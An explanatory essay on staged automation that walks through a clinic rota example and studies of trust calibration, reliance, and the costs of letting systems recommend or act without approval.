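# Recommending before acting: staged automation and the calibration of user trust

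## What it means to stage automation, and how trust is measured

Staged automation is the practice of giving a computer system authority over a task in steps. At first the system only recommends actions, and a person approves, changes or rejects each one before anything happens. If that goes well, the people in charge let the system act without approval. The practice is used in cockpits, hospitals and warehouses, and software assistants that schedule meetings were already moving from suggesting to acting in the 1990s. The usual reasoning is that people learn during the first stage how far they can trust the system, and catch its mistakes while they learn. To test whether this happens, researchers need fairly exact terms, because "trust" in everyday speech can mean a feeling, a habit or a decision.

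### A clinic rota in four steps

A clinic might buy software to draft its weekly staff rota, which a manager used to write by hand. Each Monday, the software uses the nurses' contracts, their leave requests and the expected number of patients to produce a rota for the following week. It sometimes makes mistakes, such as putting a nurse on shift during her approved leave or leaving Saturday night to two people who qualified last month.

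A cautious rollout begins with a **silent trial**. The software drafts a nursing rota every Monday, but the manager never sees it and keeps making her own. Someone else compares the two afterwards. The manager still makes every decision, so a bad draft can't hurt anybody. But because the nurses work only the manager's rota, nobody finds out how the software's would have worked in practice.

In the **recommendation stage**, the manager reads the draft rota and approves, edits or rejects it. She can stop an error at any point before approving it. If she is on holiday and nobody stands in for her, the clinic has no rota, which is inconvenient but easy to notice.

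In the **veto stage**, the software announces on Monday that it will publish the draft rota at noon on Wednesday unless she stops it. She has those two days to stop an error, but the software no longer requires her approval and will publish even if she hasn't looked at the draft. If she is on holiday, the clinic gets an unchecked rota that the nurses can't distinguish from a checked one.

In the **automatic stage**, the software publishes the rota on Monday straight away, and its decision stands unless the manager overrides it when she reviews the result afterwards. She can still fix Saturday's night shift on Friday, though she will have to make some phone calls and somebody will have to cancel plans. Many other tasks leave no time to correct a decision before it causes harm.

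### Levels, stages, and who has to speak up

The scale that researchers most often use for steps like these goes back to Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. Their subject was remote-controlled underwater vehicles and mechanical arms. Fully autonomous robots were not available, so the practical question was how much of the job to give to a computer and how much to leave with the operator. Others have reworded the scale since. The version in the FAA's *Automation*, a chapter of a design standard that the US Federal Aviation Administration issued in 2003, runs like this from bottom to top:

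1. The system gives no help.
2. It lists every possible action.
3. It narrows the list to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out an action once a person approves.
6. It gives a person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, then tells the person.
8. It acts, and tells the person only on request.
9. It acts, and tells the person only if the system judges this necessary.
10. It acts entirely on its own.

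The recommendation stage sits at level 5, the veto stage at level 6 and the automatic stage at level 7 or above. If the manager has to copy the draft into the clinic's calendar herself, that is level 4. The silent trial doesn't really fit on the list, because the list ranks authority and the software has none in a silent trial, however much work it does. Moving from level 5 to level 6 changes the default, so that a distracted manager lets everything through instead of holding it up. For tasks with greater uncertainty and risk, the FAA advises designers to go no further than suggesting a preferred option, which is level 4, below even one-click approval.

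A single ladder also doesn't show which part of the work the system does. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offers a framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far. It divides a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. For the rota, these are collecting the leave requests, working out how many nurses each shift needs, choosing who works when, and publishing the result. The clinic's software does the first three from the first week of the silent trial, so publication is the only stage it takes over later. Researchers rate a system's degree of automation higher when it reaches later stages and leaves less to the person, and a meta-analysis has since used that ranking to compare experiments. Parasuraman and colleagues also warn that automation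 changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. A manager who goes from writing rotas to approving them has a different job, and skill at the old one may not carry over.

Aviation researchers have their own terms for the two sides of the line between levels 5 and 6. Under *management by consent*, the automation can't act until the pilot explicitly agrees. On the Airbus A320, for example, a programmed descent from cruising height does not begin until the pilot enables it. Under *management by exception*, which includes both the veto and automatic stages, the automation can start actions on its own, and the pilot steps in when something looks wrong.

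The 206 airline pilots surveyed in *Automation management strategies pilot preferences and operational experiences* strongly preferred management by consent, in which automation asks before acting. The reason they gave most often was control. They were more inclined towards management by exception, in which automation acts unless the pilot intervenes, when time was short, workload was high or the task mattered less. This preference is easy to defend for less important tasks. It is harder to defend when pilots are rushed or busy, because they are then also less likely to notice that they need to intervene, and 78.2% of respondents said that automation had surprised them at some point.

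One weakness of consent is that the person may agree without understanding the proposal. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems: When and why it breaks down*, Olson and Sarter (2001) studied how time pressure, display design and the type of conflict affect a pilot's ability to make an informed decision about what the machine proposes. They asked 30 Boeing 757 pilots to fly eight descent scenarios.

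### Trust, reliance and calibration

*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, gives the standard definitions of trust and reliance. Trust is "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person could lose something by it. Reliance is behaviour, such as using the automation, following it or leaving it switched on. The review borrows from social psychology a chain that runs from beliefs to attitudes to intentions to behaviour, in which trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour. Trust guides reliance but does not determine it, because workload and confidence in one's own skill also matter. An operator may also trust an automatic controller but have no time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves.

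Calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the automation can do. Lee and See call too much trust overtrust, which leads to misuse. Their example is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew failed to intervene while a faulty navigation system let the ship drift off course for 24 hours, until it ran aground. They call too little trust distrust, which leads to disuse, as when operators in paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. More trust is therefore not always better, and a clinic that reports rising trust in its rota software also needs to report how often the software is right before readers can judge whether the rise is good or bad.

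Two refinements matter for staging. *Resolution* is how finely trust varies with capability. A manager with poor resolution trusts software that is right 70% of the time about as much as software that is right 95% of the time. *Specificity* is whether trust applies to particular functions and moments or to the system as a whole. If the rota software is excellent in ordinary weeks and poor around public holidays, a manager whose single level of trust matches its average performance will trust it too little in ordinary weeks and too much around holidays.

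Lee and See name three bases of trust in automation: performance (what the automation does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). A manager who approves rotas week after week learns plenty about performance but perhaps very little about process or purpose, and trust with a single basis can be fragile.

Trust is harder to measure than to define. In *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023) surveyed 96 papers on attempts to bring people's trust into line with a system's abilities. Researchers most often combined questionnaires with records of behaviour, such as how often people complied with the system. The questionnaires ranged from well-tested scales to a single improvised question.

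The most common way to judge calibration was to give some people a reliable system and others an unreliable one, and to check that the first group reported more trust. People can pass this test and still trust a system too much. If managers rate software that is right 90% of the time at 6 out of 7, and software that is right 60% of the time at 5, the ratings are in the right order, but the 5 may still be far too high. Wischnewski and colleagues make this objection themselves.

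A stricter method is to calculate the ideal behaviour and measure how far people depart from it. In one experiment, participants looked for dangerous vehicles in a set of images and could check each image themselves or delegate it to an automated aid. Given the aid's reliability and the rewards for speed and accuracy, the experimenters could say that delegating 18 images was too many and 10 too few. Eighteen of the surveyed papers included a behavioural measure of this kind. Such a measure provides a standard as well as a ranking, but it measures reliance rather than trust, since a participant who delegates too much may simply want less work.

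Two findings in the same survey are reasons for caution in applying this literature to a real clinic. First, the survey found no field studies. The experiments took place online or in laboratories, and few of them recruited experts. Second, the surveyed tasks fell into two kinds, which require different amounts of trust. In cooperative tasks, such as the recommendation stage, the person can accept or reject each piece of advice. In delegated tasks, such as the automatic stage, the person has to accept or reject the system as a whole, and so depends on it more. A manager may say in March that she trusts the software, when she can still overrule it every Monday, but her answer may not hold once the software acts automatically.

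### A hundred proposals

Two managers, Ruth and Tom, run similar clinics with the same software. Each receives 100 rota proposals, of which 90 are right and 10 are wrong. Ruth accepts all 100. Tom accepts 80 of the right ones and 2 of the wrong ones.

| | Ruth | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate (accepted ÷ all proposals) | 100 ÷ 100 = 100% | 82 ÷ 100 = 82% |
| Catch rate (wrong and stopped ÷ all wrong) | 0 ÷ 10 = 0% | 8 ÷ 10 = 80% |
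| Overreliance (wrong and accepted ÷ all wrong) | 10 ÷ 10 = 100% | 2 ÷ 10 = 20% |
| Underreliance (right and rejected ÷ all right) | 0 ÷ 90 = 0% | 10 ÷ 90 = 11% |

Overreliance is the share of wrong proposals that a manager accepts, or one minus the catch rate, and each such acceptance is a commission error. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues, 2025) lists several definitions of reliance in use, including the ratio of following to not following wrong advice, and a two-dimensional measure that separates behaviour towards right advice from behaviour towards wrong advice. The two-dimensional measure is safer, because any single number can rank the worse manager higher. If we count good decisions, for example, Ruth, who never reads the proposals, scores 90 because she accepts 90 right ones, while Tom scores only 88 because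 he accepts 80 right ones and stops 8 wrong ones.

Whether Tom's checking is worth it depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Let *w* be the harm from a wrong rota that gets through and *r* the harm from rejecting a right one. Ruth's mistakes do 10*w* of harm and Tom's do 2*w* + 10*r*, so Tom does better when 8*w* is more than 10*r*, that is, when a wrong rota does over 1.25 times as much harm as a needless rejection. In a clinic it surely does. But at ten minutes a rota, Tom spends nearly 17 hours checking the hundred proposals, or about two hours for each wrong one he stops.

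Suppose both managers expect 90 of the next 100 proposals to be right. Their trust is equal and perfectly calibrated, but their acceptance rates still differ by 18 points because Ruth has a ward to run and Tom has to sign the rota. Neither the trust rating nor the acceptance rate is faulty, since they measure different things.

Looking for an acceptance rate that equals the system's reliability doesn't help either. If a system is right 90% of the time, a third manager could match that rate by approving nine drafts in ten at random, but would catch on average only one in ten of the wrong rotas. Tom differs from this manager because he can tell a wrong rota from a right one, which is a skill at the task that no level of trust in the software can provide.

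Users can also accept part of a proposal. A manager may keep a draft but move one nurse, and the clinic has to decide whether this counts as acceptance. Ashktorab and colleagues met the same problem with people who edited answers from a language model. Some participants added the model's answer to their own correct one even where the two conflicted, so they neither followed the advice nor rejected it.

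More fundamentally, the table assumes that somebody knows which ten rotas were wrong. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that calibration depends on such knowledge. They think it suits "small-world" problems, where the options and outcomes are known, and that researchers stretch it too far when they apply it to problems with unclear goals. They also point out that some studies use how often people agree with a system as a measure of trust, while others use it as a measure of reliance.

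A nursing rota includes some decisions that can be checked against a correct answer and some that can't. Anyone can check whether a nurse is scheduled during her leave or whether Saturday night has a senior on duty. There is no correct answer to check against when deciding whether the weekend shifts are fair or whether two colleagues who have fallen out should share a night, and the manager's view of fairness may drift towards whatever the software keeps proposing. Calibrating trust makes good sense for the checkable decisions. For the others, calling a recommendation "wrong" can only mean that a named person, applying a stated standard, would have decided otherwise.

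### Three claims for staging

People who argue for a recommendation stage usually make three claims at once, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

Staged automation calibrates trust. By watching the software's proposals succeed and fail, the manager comes to expect about as much from it as it can deliver. Testing this requires comparing her expectations with the software's reliability over time, and comparing her with someone who had the automatic version from the start.

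*It stops errors before they do harm.* The catch rate matters most here, but it is hard to measure. At one rota a week, 100 proposals take almost two years and include ten wrong ones, so Tom's 80% catch rate is based on only ten errors. A clinic with better software would have even fewer errors to measure it from.

Recommending before acting produces evidence about the system. By the time the clinic considers automatic publication, it has a long record of proposals and decisions. But an approval shows only that somebody accepted a proposal, not that the proposal was correct. Ruth accepted all 100 proposals, so a clinic that treated acceptance as correctness would conclude from her record that the software never fails. Tom's record would lead it to conclude that the software is right 82% of the time, when the real rate is 90%. Only an independent check of the rotas gives the true figure.

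Any one of these claims can be true while another is false. Ruth's expectation that 90 in 100 rotas will be right is exactly calibrated, but she doesn't stop any rotas. A silent trial produces evidence about the software but doesn't change the manager's trust, because she never sees a draft.

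## How trust changes as recommendations succeed and fail

Each time one of the software's draft rotas turns out right or wrong, the clinic's manager has a reason to trust the software slightly more or slightly less. A wrong recommendation usually lowers trust by more than a right one raises it. Some of this difference is probably bias, but even someone who judged a good system's record fairly would react more strongly to its failures than to its successes. Experience also changes how carefully people check recommendations, and that change can last after their trust has recovered.

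### One recommendation at a time

Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, asked 75 people to rate their trust in an automated aid after every recommendation. The participants studied a series of pictures and then saw 40 pairs, each with one picture they had studied and one they hadn't. For each pair, they picked a picture, saw which one the aid recommended, picked again, learned whether their final choice was right, and rated their trust from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70% of the time for some participants and 80% or 90% for others.

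| First choice | Aid's recommendation | Final choice | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

Two other combinations, in which people contradicted both the aid and their own first choice, hardly ever occurred. On average across the rows, trust fell by about 4.3 points after a wrong recommendation and rose by about 1.6 after a right one, a ratio of 2.7 to 1.

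People also judged the aid by how things turned out. Participants who stuck to a right answer against the aid's bad advice lowered their rating of it by 3.7 points, while those who gave up a right answer because of the advice lowered it by 5.0. The aid was equally wrong in both cases. So a bad rota that the manager catches will probably damage her trust less than one that reaches the ward. This helps during the recommendation stage, when she can stop errors before they do harm. But if the software later publishes rotas by itself, more of its errors will do damage, and her trust may fall even if its error rate stays the same.

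By the fortieth pair, average trust was 57 for the aid that was right 70% of the time, 74 for the 80% aid and 82 for the 90% aid. Yang and colleagues detected no effect of reliability on the size of individual adjustments in trust, but the less reliable aids gave people more failures to react to.

### A fair tally

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, describe this process with a simple statistical model. They represent a person's trust as a Beta distribution, a curve over the numbers from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two quantities, *a* and *b*. We can think of *a* as the person's tally of good experiences and *b* as the tally of bad ones. Expected trust is then

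trust = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

Each success adds to *a* and each failure adds to *b*, in amounts equal to the weights the person gives to success and failure. Someone who has never used the system still has starting values, which represent what training, reputation or temperament has led her to expect. The larger *a* + *b* is at the start, the more firmly she holds that expectation.

If the manager starts with *a* = 18 and *b* = 2, her trust is 18/20, or 90%. A wrong rota with a weight of 1 raises *b* to 3 and lowers her trust to 18/21, or 85.7%. Nine right rotas then bring it back to 27/30, or 90%. If she gives the failure a weight of 2, her trust drops to 18/22, or 81.8%, and she needs 18 right rotas to return to 36/40. In general, when each success has a weight of 1, restoring her trust after a failure of weight *w* takes *w* × *a*/*b* successes, where *a* and *b* are the values before the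 failure.

With a weight of 1, the manager isn't biased, but the failure still affects her trust more than a success would. A right rota would have raised her trust from 90% to only 90.5%, whereas the wrong one lowered it by 4.3 points, nine times as much. She already expected success, so another success taught her little. A calibrated observer would also need nine right rotas to restore her trust after a wrong one. Software that is right nine times in ten produces nine successes for each failure on average, so her trust would return to 90% by the time the next failure is expected. If she counts the failure double, she needs nine more right rotas, and only those additional nine reflect an overreaction.

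This allows a rough check of the picture experiment. If successes and failures carry equal weight, the fall in trust after a failure divided by the rise after a success equals trust divided by one minus trust. If we treat the ratings as probabilities, which is a generous assumption, the average trust of about 71 across the three groups at the end gives a ratio of 2.4. The observed ratio was 2.7, so on that assumption, equal weighting would produce most of the asymmetry.

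The model fits people reasonably well. *Trust Calibration and Trust Respect* (2021) reports that Guo and Yang tested it on data from 39 people who worked with four drones in a simulated surveillance mission, and its typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model also explains why trust becomes steadier with experience. If the manager's tallies were 180 and 20, a wrong rota would lower her trust by less than half a percentage point, although it would still take nine right ones to restore it. But a long tally gives last year's rotas as much weight as last week's, so if a software update makes the drafts worse, an experienced user will be slow to notice. *TIP* (2023) extends the model to teams, in which people also adjust their trust when a colleague reports theirs, so a new manager may start with part of her predecessor's tally.

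### What an early failure teaches

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, measured trust, checking and errors together. In the second of two experiments, 88 engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system in a space capsule. When a fault occurred, an automated aid diagnosed it, listed the repairs, and carried them out once the student confirmed, as a system would at the recommendation stage. Before confirming, students could check the diagnosis by clicking on gauges and history graphs, each of which stayed visible for ten seconds. For most faults, two to four readings were enough.

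The experimenters divided the students at random into four groups of 22. Two of the groups saw the aid give a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. The aid then gave either 5 correct diagnoses in a row, over half an hour, or 20, over two hours. It then gave every student a wrong diagnosis, and the experimenters recorded who followed it. They had told all the students to expect five half-hour blocks, so none of them knew when the session would end.

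| Students who followed the final wrong diagnosis | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No early failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 | 9 of 44 (20.4%) |
| Early failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 2 of 44 (4.5%) |

The students rated their trust on a ten-point scale, in a question hidden among 17 others. In the longer sessions, students who had seen no failure trusted the aid more over the first three blocks. When it failed, their trust fell to slightly below its starting level. Students who had seen an early failure lost trust sharply, and their trust was still low after five correct diagnoses. It recovered over the next ten but never caught up with the other group's. Manzey and colleagues estimate that it took about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for the one failure.

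Whether 20 successes is too many depends on how accurate the students initially expected the aid to be. If they expected it to be right 95% of the time, *a*/*b* is 19, and a tally that gave successes and failures equal weight would also need about 20 successes to offset the failure. If they expected 90%, they counted the one failure as slightly more than two. A rating between "not at all" and "absolutely" doesn't show which accuracy they expected.

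Students who had seen the early failure checked the aid more thoroughly for the whole session, even as their trust recovered. They looked at 97.4% of the readings they needed to verify its correct diagnoses, compared with 92.0% for students who hadn't seen the failure. Perhaps later successes changed their estimate of how often the aid was wrong, but they still knew that it could be. For the clinic, this means that a manager's trust rating is a poor guide to whether she still reads the drafts. Her rating might return to its old level while she goes on checking as carefully as she did the week after the mistake.

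A difference of five points in checking seems too small to explain a fourfold difference in errors, and the students' answers afterwards suggest another explanation. The experimenters stopped the simulation as soon as each student had decided, and asked what he or she had seen. Of the 11 who followed the wrong diagnosis, 6 had skipped at least one necessary reading. The other 5 had looked at all the necessary readings, but 4 of them couldn't correctly recall what they had looked at. Three of those 4 reported a normal nitrogen flow when the gauge had shown a much lower one. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway. Among the 77 who caught the error, 4 had similar trouble recalling the readings. Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". It suggests that a clinic can't reliably measure how carefully a manager reviews a draft by logging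 whether he or she opened it.

The counts are very small, and in a group of 22, one student changes the error rate by 4.5 percentage points. By the experimenters' own test, the probability of a difference as large as 9 against 2 arising by chance is under 3%. An exact test, which suits small counts better, gives about 5%, and it would give about 20% if one of the nine errors had occurred among the students with an early failure instead. The comparison between 5 and 20 correct diagnoses is weaker still. Students without an early failure made fewer errors after the longer run, which is the opposite of what we would expect if success made people careless. Students with an early failure made more, which might mean that the effect of the failure was fading, but neither difference is large enough to interpret. Manzey and colleagues also point out that the effects they compressed into a few hours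 develop over months or years in real workplaces. The result on checking is firmer than the result on errors because it draws on all the diagnoses in a session, not only the last one.

### Systems that improve, and first impressions

So far the aid's reliability has been fixed, but suppliers often use a recommendation stage to improve their software, and they hope users will notice. Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues (2024), in *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, tested whether they do, using a deliberately difficult task. Participants saw an image of blue and orange squares for 1.2 seconds and had to say which colour covered more of it. The split was only 51 to 49. An automated aid recommended an answer each time. Over 300 trials, its reliability rose from 50% to 100% in ten-point steps for 53 people, and fell from 100% to 50% for 45 others.

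Trust held up for a while and then fell in the group whose aid got worse. It also fell in the group whose aid got better, even though those participants were giving more right answers with its help. In a second experiment, 49 people began with an aid that was right 70% of the time and improved to 100% by the fourth of six blocks. Their trust rose until the fourth block and then levelled off. Rittenberg and colleagues conclude that people should start using automation only once its reliability reaches around 70%.

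The advice is sensible, but the evidence for that threshold is weak. People who started with the aid at 70% trusted it less in the first block than those who started at 50%, so a better first impression can't be why their trust later rose. The two groups were also in separate experiments, so participants were not randomly assigned to a starting level. Participants in both experiments were never told whether an answer was right, and the images were hard to judge, so they had little way of telling that the aid had improved.

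In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, Holland and Neyedli (2025) gave 80 people the same colour task with the same rising or falling reliability, but told them the right answer after every trial. Trust stayed flat in both groups instead of following the aid's reliability. It was higher throughout among people who had begun with the perfect aid, even when that aid was right only half the time. This suggests that a first impression can outlast a large change in the aid's reliability, even when people learn the right answer every time.

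People may adapt their behaviour to an aid's reliability better than they adapt their trust ratings. The participants' accuracy rose and fell with the aid's reliability, but it would have done so even if they had accepted its advice at a constant rate, because better advice produces better answers. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024) measured adaptation more directly in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*. They had people answer before and after seeing the recommendation, and counted how often people switched to the aid's answer when it differed from their own. Among the 80 people they analysed, switching tended to rise as the aid improved and fall as it deteriorated, while trust ratings did not change. The two trends differed significantly from each other, but neither was significant alone, so the adjustment was modest. The researchers had also excluded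 59 of the 139 people they recruited, mainly because their unaided answers were little better than guesses.

Users also carry some of their trust in an AI system from one task to the next. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people used one simulated AI system for three tasks: spotting grammatical errors (where it was right 30% of the time), planning a day's travel (60%), and answering questions about pictures (90%). In each of ten trials per task, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, saw the correct answer, and estimated how likely the AI was to be right next time. Participants whose estimate was 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next with an estimate about 3 points higher.

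Biswas and colleagues consider any carry-over irrational because the jobs are unrelated, which seems too strict. The participants knew they were dealing with a single system, and its performance at one job is some evidence of its maker's competence at others. Still, the inference misled participants in this experiment, and it could easily mislead a manager too. If the rota software drafts excellent summaries of leave requests, she may assume it is equally good at balancing night shifts.

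Within each job, participants revised their estimates in the right direction, but typically only about half as far as they should have. The experimenters had first asked each participant how a single right or wrong answer would change their estimate. They used the replies to calculate how firmly the participant held the initial belief, in effect the size of *a* + *b*, and from that how far each later answer should move the estimate. For example, someone who gives the AI a 60% chance of being right, with a belief worth ten observations, should move up by 3.6 points after a right answer. Because participants moved too little, many of their estimates were still well short of the AI's true accuracy after the ten trials in each job. A clinic that produces one rota a week would take over two months to produce ten.

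### Prompting people to reconsider

If people adjust their trust slowly, perhaps the system can prompt them. Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, asked participants to inspect a road for potholes by flying a simulated drone along it. At each checkpoint, they could use the drone's automatic inspection or examine the image themselves. The automatic inspection was right 90% of the time for the first six checkpoints. Then a thunderstorm began and its reliability dropped to 50%, while manual inspection was right about 86% of the time. An on-screen indicator showed the drop.

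The indicator and the thunder had very little effect. Without another cue, people inspected 15% of the images themselves in good weather and 22% in the storm, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Other participants received a cue whenever they chose automatic inspection in the storm and had also chosen it at one or both of the previous two checkpoints. Manual inspection rose to 37% with a red warning triangle or a drone with cartoon eyes, 42% with a falling tone, and 63% with the sentence "This choice might not be a good idea".

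This shows that a message at the moment of decision can work where a permanent display does not. It doesn't quite show that trust became better calibrated, because the message is close to an instruction and people may have obeyed it without reassessing the drone. Overall accuracy in the storm was 72% with the message and 60% with no cue, but the differences in accuracy among the groups were not statistically significant. A separate measure of how well people told potholes from clear road did improve. The results also exclude 78 of the 194 participants, who strayed off the route and ran out of time. The method also requires a way to detect when the system has become less reliable than the person. If rota software could identify its bad weeks that accurately, it might do better to leave them blank for the manager to fill in.

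In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) based their prompts on the user's trust. Doctors diagnosed 30 written cases with a simulated AI assistant, and laypeople answered science questions with one. After each case or question, participants learned the right answer and rated their trust from 0 to 10. Doctors whose first diagnosis differed from the assistant's switched to a wrong AI diagnosis 26% of the time at high trust and 8% at lower trust. At low trust, doctors rejected 68% of the AI's correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. Differences between doctors may explain part of this, since less confident doctors may both trust the assistant more and defer to it more often.

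The experimenters then gathered stronger evidence by randomly assigning participants to different versions of the assistant. In one version, the assistant added reasons why its recommendation might be wrong whenever trust was above 8. This reduced wrong acceptances at those moments by 10% to 23%. The benefit was smaller when the assistant added such reasons every time, perhaps because people stopped reading them. In the science task, a ten-second pause before users could answer also helped when trust was high. Showing a message that "the AI is thinking" when trust was low did not help. These prompts are hard to use in practice because they require a new trust rating after every decision. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from behaviour alone but could not do it accurately enough. A dispatcher who makes a decision every minute would not agree to rate the software each time, though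 a manager who makes one a week might.

### The trouble with a flawless start

These findings create a dilemma for anyone planning a recommendation stage, because an early, visible error seems to teach people to check the system but may also persuade them to give up on it, a reaction researchers call *algorithm aversion*. According to Biswas and colleagues' summary of earlier work, a few visible errors can lower trust by more than Bayes' rule would justify, and people then rely less even on algorithms that outperform the alternative.

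This is compatible with their own finding that people update too little, because a person can give too little weight to both successes and failures while discounting successes more. In the Beta model, someone who halves the weight of every success and every failure updates more slowly, but still needs nine successes to return to a starting trust of 90% after one failure. Aversion requires her to discount successes more than failures.

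The space capsule experiment could hardly have detected abandonment, because its participants were paid volunteers completing a single session. A manager who loses patience with rota software can return to her spreadsheet, but then she sees no more drafts that might change her mind. The drone simulation had the same problem, because it showed the automatic result only to people who chose it. Okamura and Yamada note that misplaced trust can perpetuate itself in this way. A recommendation stage avoids the problem as long as the manager keeps receiving drafts. Even if she rejects every one, she can compare them with the rotas she writes herself, and she may eventually notice that the software's versions have fewer gaps.

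Her power to change the drafts probably helps too. In the picture experiment, among people who received bad advice, those who overruled it and got the answer right lost the least trust. That fits the idea that we forgive errors more easily when we can correct them, but everyone in the experiment made the final decision, so we can't compare them with people who didn't.

A recommendation stage can also cause problems when nothing goes wrong. Whether a manager sees an early error is partly luck. If the software is right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance of five correct rotas in a row is 59%, and the chance of 20 in a row is 12%. At 99% accuracy, the chance of 20 in a row is 82%. Two clinics with identical software could therefore end the same trial period with quite different habits of checking. The problem gets worse as the software improves, because more managers will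 finish the stage without seeing an error.

Showing people a failure on purpose takes luck out of it. Manzey and colleagues suggest that designers of training should consider giving operators practical experience of an aid's failures. The clinic could plant a wrong recommendation in a practice rota for a past week, so that no nurse would work it. The trainer could then explain that the mistake was planted, so the manager would have no reason to count it against the software's real record. None of these experiments tested whether a failure that people know is staged teaches checking as well as one that surprises them. If it doesn't, the clinic would have to plant the error without warning. Based on the estimate from the space capsule, the manager's trust would then need about 20 good rotas to recover, or nearly five months at one a week.

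## What changes when a system acts instead of recommending

If the clinic lets its software publish rotas instead of proposing them, the manager's job changes even though the rotas stay the same. She may notice fewer mistakes and find it harder to write a rota herself if the software breaks down. Researchers study such effects by comparing how people perform with systems that have different amounts of authority. None of these systems gains authority by doing well, so the experiments don't test a gradual handover, but they do show what each stage is like to work in. Their results suggest that much of the harm people fear from automatic action already occurs when a system recommends.

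### Eighteen experiments compared by rank

The broadest evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, describe its finding as the "lumberjack effect", because taller trees fall harder. With more automation, people perform better and work less hard while the system functions, but they understand less of what is going on and cope worse when it fails.

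Few of the experiments reported the size of their effects, so the analysts worked with ranks. Within each experiment, they ranked the systems by degree of automation. They then ranked the results, treating two systems as tied unless the difference between them was statistically significant. Finally, they measured how well the two rankings agreed, using a statistic called Kendall's tau:

tau = (*C* − *D*) / √(*m* × *n*)

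Here *C* is the number of pairs of systems that are in the same order in both rankings, and *D* is the number in opposite orders. The two rankings have *m* and *n* untied pairs, respectively. Tau is +1 if results always improve with more automation and −1 if they always get worse.

One of the 18 experiments compared working by hand with three increasingly automated aids, giving six pairs of conditions to compare. All three aids beat working by hand, and the most automated aid beat the other two, which tied. Five pairs were therefore in the expected order and one was tied, so tau was 5/√(6 × 5), or .913. The analysts averaged the tau values across the experiments.

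| What the experiments measured | Experiments | Average tau | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +.509 | under .001 |
| Manual performance after the automation breaks down | 9 | −.337 | .031 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.294 | .049 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −.242 | .056 |

Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening and what is likely to happen next. Some experiments measured it with questions, and others inferred it from mistakes, such as following wrong advice.

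The benefit in the first row is much better established than the costs. The analysts used one-tailed tests, which look for an effect only in the predicted direction. Two-tailed tests would double the *p*-values, so neither the loss of manual performance nor the loss of awareness would reach the usual threshold of .05. Results also varied across the individual experiments. With more automation, situation awareness was lower in five, no different in four, and higher in two. The method also ignores effect size, so a small but significant loss counts as much as a large one.

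The analysts then looked separately at six experiments comparing systems that only analyse information with systems that also select an action. The trade-off was much steeper here, with a tau of +.68 for performance while the automation worked and −.90 for manual performance after it broke down. The analysts concluded that the drawbacks of automation are most likely to appear when a system goes from analysing information to selecting an action. Their explanation is that people given a ready-made choice do not have to work out what is going on, as they would if they chose an action themselves.

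A recommendation is a ready-made choice, so if the analysts are right, the clinic crosses the boundary as soon as the software proposes a rota. A recommendation stage then can't protect it from these problems. But a system can fail by producing something wrong or by no longer working, and a recommendation stage may help with only one of these failures.

### When the system is wrong

The experiment with three aids was the first of the two by Manzey and colleagues and used the same simulated life-support system as their later experiment on early failures. Of 56 engineering students, 14 worked without help and 14 with each aid. One aid only diagnosed faults. Another also listed the repairs, which the student carried out by hand. The most automated aid did both and carried out the repairs itself once the student approved.

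All the students worked by hand in the first and last of five 40-minute blocks. In the middle three, the aids diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then got one wrong. The experimenters had told students that their aid was not perfect and that they should check it.

| Aid | Misdiagnosed the final fault | Average time to identify a fault | Manual control afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 of 14 (7.1%) | – | – |
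| Diagnosed | 6 of 14 (42.9%) | 28.3 seconds | Better than before |
| Also recommended repairs | 7 of 14 (50%) | 28.5 seconds | Better than before |
| Also acted once approved | 5 of 14 (35.7%) | 20.9 seconds | Slightly worse than before |

Students with an aid did much worse than those without one. Eighteen of the 42 with an aid followed its wrong diagnosis, while 13 of the 14 without one diagnosed the fault correctly. By an exact test, a gap this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time. The differences among the three aids were not significant, but the groups were so small that the test could easily have missed a real difference. The error rate was 14 percentage points higher with the recommending aid than with the acting aid, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 22 points lower to 51 points higher.

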